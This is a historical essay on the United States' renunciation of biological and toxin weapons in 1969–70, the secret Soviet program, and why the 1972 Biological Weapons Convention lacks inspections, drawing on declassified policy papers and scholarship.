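# The United States' Renunciation of Biological Weapons and the Secret Soviet Program

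## What were biological weapons in 1969, and who had them?

A biological weapon is a microorganism or toxin prepared to cause disease or death in people, animals or crops, together with the means to deliver it. In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union both had such weapons. On November 25 of that year President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up its own, whether or not any other country followed. In April 1972 both governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans the weapons. The Soviet government then built the largest biological weapons program in history, much of it hidden within a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The program's scale became known only after scientists who had worked in it defected.

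### Germs, gases and toxins

Much of what follows about the American side comes from papers that officials wrote for Nixon's decision. The longest is the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a formerly secret report to the National Security Council, which advises the president on defense and foreign policy. The group counted bacteria, viruses, fungi and rickettsiae (small bacteria that live inside host cells) as possible biological agents. An "agent" is the germ itself, as distinct from the bomb or aircraft that carries it.

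Biological weapons differ from chemical weapons mainly in how slowly they act. Nerve gas works quickly enough for an army to use it to win a battle, but a germ has to incubate, and troops who inhale it may go on fighting for days. An army needs large quantities of a chemical to get the effect it wants, whereas a small amount of a biological agent could in principle infect people over hundreds of square miles. Nobody could be confident of how far the effects would spread, and with some diseases the first victims would infect others. Biological agents also decay in storage, and the United States was spending about $1.5 million a year to replace what it had lost.

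Unlike a nuclear explosion, a biological attack leaves buildings standing and might pass for a natural epidemic. In a summary for a meeting in October 1969, National Security Council staff thought it unlikely that anyone would detect a clandestine attack or identify the attacker. They also judged that virtually any industrial nation could produce biological agents. The laboratories and fermenters involved are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and military uses.

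The same staff described biological weapons as relatively uncontrollable and unreliable. Jonathan Tucker, an arms control specialist, disagreed in *Biological warfare* (2000), a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He argued that American field trials had shown the agents to be fairly predictable, and that none of the germs in the American arsenal passed from person to person. A footnote in the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's report also concedes that, given large safety zones, forces could control the effects in anything short of a strategic attack. Contagion depends on which disease a country chooses. The Soviet military chose both anthrax and smallpox, and anthrax does not spread between people the way smallpox does.

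A toxin is a poison that a living organism makes, such as the one that causes botulism. It is not alive, so like a chemical weapon, it cannot multiply in a victim or spread to the next one. But because it comes from an organism, officials were unsure whether the rules for chemical or biological weapons applied. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, a collection of declassified documents, mentions a meeting at which a Navy captain had to explain to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, what a toxin was and how it differed from a nerve agent. Because of this confusion, Nixon's announcement in November 1969 did not mention toxins, and he had to extend it to them in February 1970.

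### The Geneva Protocol

The main international law on biological weapons in 1969 was the Geneva Protocol, which governments signed on June 17, 1925, after the gas attacks of the First World War. It bans the use in war of poisonous gases and, at Poland's suggestion, of "bacteriological methods of warfare". It does not limit the development, production or storage of either kind of weapon.

Even the ban on use had gaps. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that the Protocol works as a contract in which the parties owe restraint only to one another. A state could therefore use germs against an enemy that had never joined, and if one side in a war broke the rule, the other could answer with the same weapons. Several governments, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, stated this in formal reservations when they joined. The Protocol therefore came close to a promise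 not to use the weapons first, and a government could keep that promise while holding a full arsenal. The 1972 Convention forbids possession, and each state separately binds itself "never under any circumstances" to have the weapons, even if another country cheats.

The United States had signed the Protocol but had not ratified it. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported the treaty favorably in 1926, but the full Senate did not vote on it. A treaty history on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's website attributes this to lobbying by the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry. President Truman withdrew the Protocol from the Senate after the Second World War, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

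Japan had not ratified it either, and Japan is the clearest case of a country using biological weapons in a modern war. Its army ran a secret germ warfare program, Unit 731, in occupied Manchuria and experimented on prisoners there. In 1940 it spread plague in Chinese towns and villages. Yet in 1969 the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group told the National Security Council that, as far as was known, nobody had used biological agents in modern times. This was wrong, and part of the American government had good reason to know it. Tucker recounts that American intelligence officers tracked down the unit's founder, Shiro Ishii, after the war and granted him immunity from prosecution in exchange for his data.

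### The American arsenal

The United States began its offensive program during the Second World War. An offensive program works to produce usable weapons, not just protection against them. Its early purpose was retaliation. In the spring of 1944 Winston Churchill asked the American government for 500,000 anthrax bombs to use against Germany if Hitler attacked Britain with germs. The war ended before the Indiana factory that was to make the bombs was ready.

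Most of the work in the decades that followed took place at three sites. Scientists did the research at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The Army ran tests at Dugway Proving Ground in the Utah desert, and it produced and stored biological weapons at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, writes that in the 1950s and 1960s the armed forces and the CIA absorbed chemical and biological weapons to an unprecedented degree, supported by a large network of laboratories, test ranges and production plants.

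By the late 1960s the Army had seven agents for use against people. Two were the lethal bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia. Three more agents, which cause brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, were "incapacitating", meaning planners expected most victims to fall ill but recover. The other two were botulinum toxin, which is lethal, and an incapacitating toxin produced by staphylococcus bacteria. The military also kept crop diseases, including wheat rust, for use against an enemy's food supply.

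Tucker calls the American arsenal large and sophisticated, and cites a series of trials over the Pacific in 1964 as proof that attacks on the populations of entire cities were feasible. The inventory that officials compiled in November 1969 is much less impressive. The military had no large stock of agents ready for use against people, no missiles to carry them, and only eight aircraft systems for delivering them. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001), another collection of declassified papers, lists stocks that included a little over 200 pounds of anthrax and 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. The inventory is the better guide to what the United States could have done in a war that year, because the country had shown that the weapons worked but had not built the force to use them on a large scale.

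The program was also cheap, at about $36 million a year. That was roughly a fifth of the $172 million the administration proposed to spend on chemical programs, which included tear gas and herbicides for Vietnam. Research funding had fallen by almost a quarter since its peak in fiscal year 1964.

The United States held the weapons for in-kind deterrence, which meant discouraging an attack by threatening to answer with the same type of weapon. Presidents had not held to this consistently. Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1943 that the United States would use poison gas only if its enemies did so first. Under Dwight Eisenhower, a 1959 policy paper dropped that restraint and allowed for the use of chemical and biological weapons wherever they would make the armed forces more effective, subject to the president's decision. The Kennedy administration rescinded the paper in January 1963 without a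 comprehensive replacement. In 1966 the secretary of defense wrote that a credible ability to use the weapons could deter an enemy from using them. He added that the president did not expect to authorize lethal agents before another nation had used them, but might authorize incapacitating ones "in certain situations of national urgency". So in 1969 the United States had renounced the first use of lethal germs but not of incapacitating ones. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group admitted that no document set out national policy comprehensively or definitively.

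Biological weapons act slowly, which makes them poorly suited to deterring a biological attack by threatening to respond in kind. A government would first have to work out that an outbreak was an attack and who was responsible. It would then have to strike back and wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. The National Security Council staff concluded that such retaliation could be neither timely nor effective.

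### The first Soviet program

American officials knew very little about the Soviet weapons they were supposed to deter. They had evidence of a militarily significant chemical stockpile, although the State Department doubted that anyone could judge its size. The intelligence agencies agreed only that the Soviet Union had the means to develop an offensive biological capability, when it had already been running an offensive program for four decades.

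*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) begins with natural epidemics. Disease caused more casualties than weapons did in Russia's wars of the early twentieth century, and between 1918 and 1922 there were 20 to 30 million cases of typhus in Soviet territory. In 1928 the Revolutionary Military Council issued a secret decree that established both offensive and defensive biological programs. The decree did not breach the Geneva Protocol, which the Soviet Union had joined that April, because the Protocol allowed governments to possess the weapons they had promised not to use first. Ten years later Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, the head of the Soviet armed forces, said publicly that the country was "fully prepared" to retaliate in kind against a chemical or biological attack. Soviet leaders, who liked to present such weapons as a vice of capitalist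 states, considered the remark a gross indiscretion.

In 1937 Abram Berlin, deputy director of the early Soviet program's main institute, caught plague while working on a vaccine. Unaware that he was infected, he traveled to Moscow, where he and two people he had infected died. The government moved the institute to an island in a lake. Many of the country's microbiologists were victims of Stalin's purges, including Yakov Fishman, the chemical warfare chief who had founded the program, and the secret police put others to work in prison laboratories. During the Second World War Soviet scientists seem to have worked more on vaccines than on weapons.

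Soviet offensive work revived in the late 1940s. The Red Army had overrun the headquarters of Unit 731 in 1945 and captured some of its staff, whose testimony suggested how much a determined effort could achieve. Soviet leaders also learned of the joint American, British and Canadian work. By the 1960s the Ministry of Defense had institutes at Kirov, at Zagorsk (for viruses) and at Sverdlovsk (for production), and a test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. Its list of agents overlapped heavily with the American one but also included plague, typhus and smallpox. A Soviet attack could therefore have started an epidemic that spread by itself, which the American weapons could not do.

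Yet by the late 1960s the program was, in Zilinskas's phrase, "treading water". Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in Biopreparat, said it had become so unproductive that the military command considered ending it. Zilinskas gives two reasons. Most senior officers in the Ministry of Defense had come to think that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, and the few specialists who ran the program had little influence over those officers. Soviet biology was also in a poor state. From the 1930s until 1964, Stalin and then Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and the state had suppressed the teaching of Mendel and Darwin. As late as the early 1970s, most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology.

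The evidence for this low point is thin. The Soviet documents remain classified, and Domaradskij's account is probably secondhand, because Biopreparat's scientists, and even its managers, were not cleared to know what the high command was deciding. In August 1967, the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued a top secret decree on what they saw as an extensive and successful American program, and called for Soviet preparations to match it. Historians know of the decree only from an entry in an archive index. Zilinskas cites it in support of Domaradskij, but it supports him only in part. It is consistent with a program that had fallen behind, but harder to reconcile with a political leadership that had lost interest.

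### From 1969 to 1992

Within about three years the two governments had taken opposite decisions about programs that were, on both sides, small beside their nuclear forces. The main dates are these:

- November 25, 1969: Nixon renounces biological weapons and limits American work to defense.
- February 1970: Nixon extends the renunciation to toxins.
- 1969–1971: At some point in these years the Soviet leadership decides on a new and much larger offensive program, which gets under way in about 1972.
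- April 10, 1972: The Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature, and the United States and the Soviet Union sign.
- March 1975: The Convention enters into force.
- 1979: Anthrax escapes from the military plant at Sverdlovsk.
- 1989: Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defects to Britain.
- December 1991: The Soviet Union dissolves.
- 1992: President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admits that the program violated the Convention and orders it to stop. In September Russia promises the United States and Britain access to its biological sites, in an agreement known as the Trilateral Statement.

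The United States kept the ban on biological weapons, while the Soviet Union secretly broke it. For most of this period, the United States had no biological weapons with which to answer a biological attack and no clear idea of what the Soviet Union was building.

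## Why did the United States give them up?

Nixon gave up biological weapons because nearly all his advisers thought the weapons had little military use, and because renouncing them would win him political credit while he kept chemical weapons. The papers and minutes of 1969 contain very little moral argument. At the decisive meeting, officials talked about deterrence, cost, Congress and publicity.

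### Scandals over chemical weapons

The pressure for a review came from controversy over chemical weapons. In March 1968 several thousand sheep died in Skull Valley, Utah, after the Army tested nerve agent at the nearby Dugway Proving Ground. Congress investigated, and more embarrassments followed. Mauroni lists the Army's dumping of old chemical munitions at sea, reports that American troops on Okinawa had been exposed to nerve agent, the United States' public admission that it kept chemical weapons in West Germany, and the use of tear gas in Vietnam. In 1969 a United Nations report called for the worldwide elimination of chemical and biological weapons.

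None of these incidents involved germs. But officials and the press used a single abbreviation, CBW, for chemical and biological warfare, so anger about nerve gas threatened both programs. Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, considered chemical weapons a necessary deterrent and wanted to protect them. At a meeting that summer, he told his staff to stop using "CBW" because it lumped two separate programs together, according to the summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

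### The review

On April 30, 1969, Laird asked Kissinger for an immediate review by the National Security Council. The same day, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations heard secret testimony on the subject, which it published in censored form that June as *Chemical and biological warfare* (1969). Kissinger shared Laird's concern and in May advised Nixon to authorize a study, citing uncertainty about American policy and growing public attention.

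On May 28, Kissinger (1969) issued *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, ordering an analysis of the threat, the circumstances in which the weapons might be useful, testing and stockpiling, the aims of research, the line between lethal and non-lethal agents, and arms control. He also asked about the effects on allies, the law, costs, the environment and public opinion. He gave the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group until September 5 to report.

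Congress began to act before the study was finished. Senator Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire proposed an amendment to the defense budget, and in August Laird endorsed a revised version, which became law in November. The law cut off money for transporting lethal agents or testing them in the open air within the United States, unless officials declared the work vital to national security and notified Congress. It also barred spending on new delivery systems designed for chemical or biological agents. Mauroni writes that all testing of live agents outside laboratories stopped as a result. So when Nixon made his decision that month, Congress was already making it hard to run an offensive program of any size.

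A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists who advised Nixon, recommended that the United States end its offensive biological work and destroy its stocks. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist known for an experiment on how DNA copies itself, lobbied Kissinger directly. He describes his part in the decision in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at the age of 94.

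In 1963 Meselson was a summer consultant to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which worked on treaties for the government. He toured Fort Detrick and asked a colonel why the Army was making anthrax there. The colonel answered that anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson thought this was a reason to stop. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had an interest in keeping weapons of mass killing expensive. By developing a cheap one, it was helping to create a weapon that poorer states could copy.

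Kissinger had an office next to Meselson's laboratory at Harvard, and the two were friends. After Nixon's election they ran into each other at the Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about biological weapons, and Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also gave Kissinger a copy of Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain*, a novel about a deadly organism from space. Kissinger passed it on to Nixon and later told Meselson that it had made a big impression.

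Meselson's argument about cheap weapons, which he calls unbeatable, is hard to find in the official papers. At a staff meeting in October, Kissinger asked whether a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that it could. Yet the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group left the point out of its three arguments against keeping lethal germs, and Kissinger left it out of his summary for Nixon. It may have persuaded Kissinger in private, but his case to the president was mostly about whether the weapons worked.

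The Department of Defense was late with its contribution, so Kissinger extended the deadline by a month. The department then produced two contradictory positions. In a paper of October 8, Laird's office proposed destroying old stocks of mustard and phosgene gas and making no more lethal chemicals until safer "binary" weapons, which keep their ingredients apart until use, were ready. It wanted to limit biological research to defense. On October 17 General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent Laird a different policy on behalf of the heads of the armed services. They opposed any promise not to use chemical or biological weapons first, and they wanted vigorous offensive and defensive research on both.

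By the end of October the chiefs were isolated. Every other agency involved, including Laird's own office, favored limiting biological work to defense.

### Wheeler's case and the replies

At the National Security Council meeting on November 18, 1969, Wheeler told Nixon that the main value of biological weapons was deterrence, according to the minutes that Mauroni reprints. If deterrence failed, the weapons would give the United States a modest ability to strike back. Without them, the president would have to answer a germ attack with a massive conventional attack or a nuclear one, and a nuclear response could escalate.

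Wheeler also argued that the weapons were cheap to keep and slow to replace. Four fifths of the program was research and testing, and the agents and delivery systems cost only about $7 million a year. The plant at Pine Bluff could start production within 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two or three years. Finally, American officials had no good way to verify what an enemy possessed.

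Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the chiefs in the staff discussions, had added two more arguments in October. He said that if the superpowers agreed to strict limits on nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. He also said that incapacitating germs might help American troops capture an island by making the defenders ill before a landing. Kissinger asked whether such germs would kill people who were already weak, and Vannoy conceded that some would die, possibly children and the elderly. Kissinger remarked at the November meeting that the American incapacitant was lethal to anyone without two nurses.

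Responding to Wheeler on retaliation, Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, said that a disease might take two weeks to incubate after an attack and that the United States would need perhaps two more to respond. Nobody knew how the disease would spread or whether it would start an epidemic. Others in the review argued that American nuclear weapons already deterred a strategic attack with lethal germs, so biological weapons added nothing.

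Mauroni objects that this last argument, although popular, is insufficient. A president without biological weapons might have to choose between a weak response and a nuclear one, and he might reasonably want something in between. This is a good objection to relying on nuclear weapons alone. But biological weapons would have been a poor intermediate option because they act slowly and the United States could deliver few of them. DuBridge thought it better to turn to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones, and Nixon was going to keep the chemical weapons. Mauroni's objection would be stronger against giving up both chemical and biological weapons.

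Wheeler's argument about verification has a similar weakness. Not knowing what was in the Soviet arsenal was a reason to keep an American one only if the American arsenal would deter the Soviets from using theirs, and whether it would was the point in dispute.

The low cost was also misleading. The existing stocks were cheap because, as Wheeler himself told Nixon, they came to pounds of agent, not tons. The National Security Council staff had advised in October that a full biological capability would require larger programs, which they considered politically unacceptable.

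The chiefs did not fight very hard. Later in the same meeting, Wheeler said they felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal defensive research program. This was close to what the other agencies wanted.

### What officials knew about the Soviet Union

The intelligence agencies had assessed Soviet capabilities in an estimate of February 13, 1969. They were fairly confident about chemical weapons and put the Soviet stockpile at around 275,000 tons of agent, although they warned that the figure might be too high. They devoted far less space to biological weapons. They wrote that nearly all the evidence available in earlier years could have reflected public health or defensive work, but that "recent evidence points to the development of BW weapons". They found some of the Soviet vaccine research suspicious and had no satisfactory innocent explanation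 for certain work on botulinum toxin.

They could not estimate which biological agents the Soviet Union might have, or how much of each. They thought it highly unlikely that Soviet leaders would use biological weapons in an opening strategic attack, because of political restraint, the vulnerability of the Soviet population and doubts about the weapons' military value.

Officials were more cautious by the autumn. Edward Proctor of the CIA told the October meeting that his agency had no information on Soviet plans to use germs secretly and had seen no biological exercises. Kissinger said a Czech chemist had told him of a major effort under way, but the chemist was not sure whether it was chemical or biological. Henry Loomis of the United States Information Agency, which handled publicity abroad, pointed out that germs were best used secretly, which would not require field exercises. Staff later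 noted that a re-examination of the evidence had made the February estimate partly out of date.

The February estimate was right that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons, but it missed the scale of the work. The National Security Council staff made a worse mistake in October, when it wrote that no country was known to regard these weapons as even an important part of its security. That may have been a fair description of the evidence, but it was badly wrong as a guide to Soviet intentions within about three years, when the much larger Soviet program got under way.

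The estimate played little part in the decision. Most officials thought that American biological weapons would be a poor response to a Soviet attack, whatever the Soviet stockpile contained. If they had known about the Soviet program, they might still have preferred better vaccines and detectors to anthrax bombs. But a president who gave up the country's biological weapons despite a known Soviet arsenal would surely have had much more trouble with the armed services and Congress.

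### Germs given up, chemicals kept

Nixon opened the November meeting by calling chemical and biological warfare a difficult and unpleasant subject about which "we have little real knowledge". Laird argued most forcefully for renunciation. He had told Kissinger the evening before that biological research was defensible but that nobody could support biological warfare. At the meeting he said that biological weapons had no deterrent quality and that treating them together with chemical weapons was a trap, because people who opposed one went on to oppose the other. He said the United States was "on the verge of losing" its chemical capability. He wanted to give up biological weapons, keep chemical ones, and have a plan for presenting this to Congress and the public.

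Nixon agreed that the two had to be separated. He called public relations very important and asked for a positive statement that would show the right kind of leadership while keeping national security in mind.

Tear gas took up much of the discussion. American troops used it in Vietnam, partly to drive enemy soldiers into the open, and many governments thought that the Geneva Protocol prohibited this. Laird said that it reduced casualties, and John Mitchell, the attorney general, wanted it for the police. Nixon said, "We need tear gas and will use it." He decided to seek ratification of the Protocol without a formal reservation but with a statement of how the United States understood it.

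The decision came a week later, on November 25. In the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), Kissinger told the agencies that the United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, lethal and incapacitating. The Defense Department was to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. Defensive research would continue, and the United States would support the principles of a British draft treaty banning biological weapons.

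Nixon gave up much less on chemical weapons. The United States would keep them to deter attacks and retaliate. He reaffirmed that it would not use lethal chemicals first and extended this promise to incapacitating ones, but he exempted tear gas and herbicides. The stockpile in West Germany could stay. Kissinger also told the agencies to stop using the term CBW, as Laird had wanted.

In his public statement that day, Nixon said that biological weapons might produce global epidemics and harm the health of future generations. The officials who wrote his briefing papers had put more weight on the weapons' slowness in retaliation and their doubtful usefulness. The warning about epidemics fitted smallpox better than the American arsenal, which contained no germ that spread easily between people. Nixon also promised that the United States would not be vulnerable to surprise, because its intelligence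 agencies would watch other countries' programs carefully.

The renunciation only partly succeeded in protecting chemical weapons. The United States kept its stockpile, but Mauroni complains that members of Congress kept treating chemical and biological weapons together, which badly hampered the Army's efforts to modernize its chemical arms. In October 1970 Congress passed further restrictions on transporting, testing, buying and disposing of lethal chemical agents and any biological agents, according to the Under Secretaries Committee's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970).

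The exemptions for Vietnam also caused disputes. In February 1971 Laird refused to join the secretary of state in asking Nixon to end all herbicide operations there at once, although the military was already phasing them out. Senators who thought that the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides held up ratification until 1975.

### The toxin dispute

Within weeks of the November announcement, the agencies were arguing over whether it covered toxins. The United States could go on stockpiling toxins for retaliation only if they counted as chemical rather than biological weapons. On December 31, Kissinger ordered another study.

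The staff had set out three options by the time Nixon decided:

- Keep the right to develop, stockpile and retaliate with toxins, however they were made. Admiral Thomas Moorer recommended this for the Joint Chiefs.
- Give up toxins made by living organisms, but keep the right to make them by chemical synthesis. Kissinger, DuBridge and Laird's deputy, David Packard, recommended this.
- Give up all toxin weapons and do only defensive research. The State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the United States Information Agency recommended this.

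The military case for toxins was weak. At a meeting on January 29, 1970, Vincent McRae, from the science adviser's office, said that gas masks gave good protection, so toxins would be useful mainly in a surprise first strike. The United States had just ruled out using chemical weapons first, and an enemy who had used toxins would presumably have masks against retaliation. Vannoy replied that the armed forces knew too little about toxins to rule them out and that they might prove the best weapon available.

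Making toxins from bacteria would also have undercut the November announcement. A plant that could produce them could also produce germs, and McRae asked whether the United States would be getting back into biological production "by the back door". The compromise of allowing only synthetic toxins removed that problem, but a country could still grow a toxin biologically and claim to have synthesized it, because the finished product would be the same either way.

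Kissinger recommended the compromise to Nixon anyway. He doubted that toxins would have much military value, but the field was new and he did not want to close it off. He also worried about the chemical arsenal. If the United States gave up one weapon made by chemical means, he wrote, people would ask why it did not give up the rest.

Nixon chose to renounce all toxin weapons. The White House announced this on February 14, 1970, and Kissinger sent the agencies the formal order, National Security Decision Memorandum 44, a few days later. Somebody wrote "Option III" above the president's initials on the memorandum in which Kissinger had recommended the compromise.

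Meselson believes that his own paper decided the matter. He recalls in Statecraft that Nixon was in Key Biscayne, Florida, with Kissinger, who telephoned a mutual friend that evening to find a missing copy. Meselson had written at length about the military properties of toxins, but he had also included a section on the president's authority and credibility. In it he quoted a question from a *Washington Post* editorial about how Nixon could renounce one such weapon and then accept botulism. Kissinger later told him that this section was the only part that mattered to Nixon.

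The timing fits Meselson's account, since the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists the paper, "What Policy for Toxins?", dated January 1970, and a *Post* editorial of January 9. But Meselson was not in Florida, and he was recalling a conversation with Kissinger from decades before. His paper was also not the only one to raise credibility. Kissinger told Nixon in a memorandum that officials at the State Department and two other agencies thought anything short of full renunciation would weaken the effect of the November announcement. Meselson's paper may have been the most memorable version of an argument Nixon had already received.

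Nixon gave up very little by choosing full renunciation, the strictest option, over Kissinger's compromise. The United States held less than 15 pounds of lethal toxin in bulk and about 100 pounds of incapacitating toxin, which the study called a token military capability. It also had obsolete toxin bullets that the Army was already getting rid of. Nobody had yet synthesized a toxin that the military wanted, and officials expected this to take at least three to five years.

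### How fully did the United States keep its promise?

The government did destroy the arsenal. In *Request for Defense's Recommendations re Destruction of Biological Weapons*, Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff reported to Kissinger that the agencies agreed on every phase of the plan to destroy the biological and toxin stocks. At Pine Bluff, between May 1971 and May 1972, the Army destroyed its agents for use against people. It got rid of the last of its stocks of crop diseases early in 1973.

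The production plant at Pine Bluff went to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, which turned it into a center for research on poisons. By January 1970 the Army had cut the research program at Fort Detrick by about a third, and in 1971 Nixon gave part of the site to cancer research. Wheeler estimated that closing the Pine Bluff plant added at least two years to the time needed to resume production, so a country that wanted to rebuild quickly would have kept it.

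The government checked its own compliance. Nixon ordered the Under Secretaries Committee, a group of senior officials from the agencies concerned, to review the chemical and biological programs every year. In *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program*, its chairman, Irwin (1971), assured the president that the committee would keep monitoring the programs. No foreign government had a right to inspect them. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who later defected, said the Soviet side assumed that the American program had continued in secret, a belief that American disinformation may have encouraged.

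In the top-secret Memorandum 35, the National Security Council also allowed research into "those offensive aspects" of biological agents that were necessary to work out defenses. Nixon did not mention this in his public statement. He said only that the United States would confine itself to defensive measures such as immunization and safety.

The exception was defensible because it is hard to design a vaccine or a detector without knowing what an enemy might use. But officials had struggled to define its limits. McRae thought a defensive program could do research but should stop short of engineering a weapon. Proctor would have drawn the line at preparing for mass production. Vannoy believed the United States needed offensive weapons to test its defenses, and Warren Nutter of the Defense Department said it was hard to draw a line. When Kissinger asked whether offensive research for defensive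 purposes would be consistent with the British draft treaty, Ronald Spiers of the State Department said no.

The clearest breach of the promise was at the CIA, which kept a store of toxins after Nixon ordered their destruction. The store, in a laboratory vault in Washington, held about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a much smaller amount of cobra venom. CIA officers came across it in 1975 and told William Colby, the agency's director, who informed the White House and Congress. That September, a Senate committee led by Frank Church held public hearings on the toxins as part of its investigation of the intelligence agencies.

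Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, testified that he had ordered the toxins destroyed, but only orally. Nathan Gordon, the CIA chemist who kept them, said he had received no such instruction and had thought the president's decision applied to the Defense Department. Kissinger had addressed both of Nixon's decision memoranda to the director of the CIA as well. But he had told the Under Secretaries Committee to review only the military's toxin programs, so its annual reviews were not designed to find a CIA stockpile.

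The CIA's retention of toxins was a small violation of Nixon's order. The toxins were not part of a military program, and nothing in the testimony suggested that Nixon or his senior advisers had meant to keep a secret reserve. But the case shows that one official could ignore a presidential decision for five years without anyone noticing, even in a government that was trying to comply.

The biodefense projects of the 1990s and after are harder to judge, because senior officials approved them and believed they were legal. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three of them. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live agent, to see how it worked. The Pentagon had built a small production plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment and run it with harmless microbes, to learn whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. It also planned to recreate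 a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, to check whether the American vaccine protected against it.

The Bush administration defended all three as protective research, which the Convention allows. Critics concentrated on the bomb. The Convention permits countries to hold germs and toxins in types and quantities that they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. A separate clause bans weapons and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes, with no exception for defense. On a strict reading, a working copy of a germ bomb is illegal whatever its builders intend. The government answered that its copy was designed for a defensive test, not for hostile use. Officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about this.

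The strict reading seems closer to the text, at least for the bomb. The case against the other two projects is weaker, because harmless microbes and small amounts of anthrax for vaccine tests can be justified as protective. None of the three was an offensive program, since the United States was not building up stocks or preparing forces to use them. But the government had not declared the projects in the yearly reports on biodefense that members of the Convention exchange, so other countries could not judge their purpose. Vannoy had described the same difficulty in January 1970, when he told Kissinger that an adversary could not tell a defensive toxin program from a full one "without fairly full inspection".

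## Why did the 1972 Convention have no inspections?

The Convention has no inspections because neither superpower would let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, and British and American officials doubted that any acceptable inspection could detect cheating. Britain, which first proposed the treaty, left inspections out of its 1969 draft. Governments have tried since 1991 to add a means of verification, but as of early December 2026 they had not agreed on one.

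### What the treaty requires

Article I forbids members to develop, make or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...", or any weapons designed to use them for hostile purposes.

The negotiators defined the ban by purpose instead of listing forbidden germs. A list would have gone out of date as scientists discovered or altered microbes, and it would have covered cultures that vaccine makers need. But under this definition, the same culture of anthrax can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another, depending on the amount and its intended use. The Netherlands and Italy suggested adding the word "protective", according to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971). The American and Soviet delegations assured the conference that the word created no loophole.

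Article II gave members nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy their stocks or turn them to peaceful use. Canada and Morocco wanted members to notify the governments that administer the treaty when they had done this. The final text does not require this notice, although the American and Soviet delegations called on members to give it. A government could therefore join without saying what weapons it had owned or what had become of them.

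A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that country under Article V, directly or through the United Nations, or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. All members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council begins.

Each of the UN Security Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, and the United States and the Soviet Union were both permanent members. Under Article VI, a complaint should also include all possible evidence, but a government that suspects a secret program may need an investigation to get that evidence.

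### The British draft

*The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'* (Zanders, 2018) traces the idea of a separate treaty on biological weapons to a meeting of British and American arms control officials in October 1967. The British wanted to leave chemical weapons out because a treaty covering them would need intrusive verification, which the Soviet Union opposed, and would start an argument with the United States over its use of tear gas in Vietnam. A biological treaty looked easier to get, although several senior British officials had serious misgivings about proposing one without verification.

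In 1968 the American government told the British that it was vehemently opposed to an unverified treaty and would feel obliged to attack any such proposal. The two governments compromised, and in August Britain gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a discussion paper instead of a draft treaty.

The paper stated that verification in the usual sense was not possible, because the same organisms had medical and veterinary uses and ordinary laboratories could grow them. Governments could either go ahead without verification or do nothing. As a partial substitute, the British suggested that a United Nations body of experts might investigate complaints. They also wanted any research that might arouse suspicion to be open to international investigation. They had considered giving the World Health Organization a role, but the minister of health advised that the organization's constitution did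 not allow this.

Fred Mulley, the minister responsible for disarmament, introduced a full draft treaty on July 10, 1969. Historians disagree about whether it provided for on-site inspection. Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan say in their study of Nixon's decision that it did not. But Leitenberg's 2014 statement to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, says that the American and Soviet negotiators deleted the draft's provision for on-site verification and its ban on research.

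CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reprints the draft, which supports Tucker and Mahan on inspections because it contains no right to visit laboratories or factories. A country that believed it was the victim of a germ attack could complain to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate and report to the Security Council. A country that suspected another of making or holding the weapons had to ask the Security Council for an investigation. Members promised to cooperate fully with the Secretary-General's representatives, so an investigation might have included a visit to a suspected site, but only after a complaint.

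Leitenberg is right about research. The British draft banned research aimed at producing the weapons, and the final treaty does not. On verification, he may have been thinking of the 1968 paper, which proposed opening suspicious research to investigation. The British dropped that proposal before they wrote the draft.

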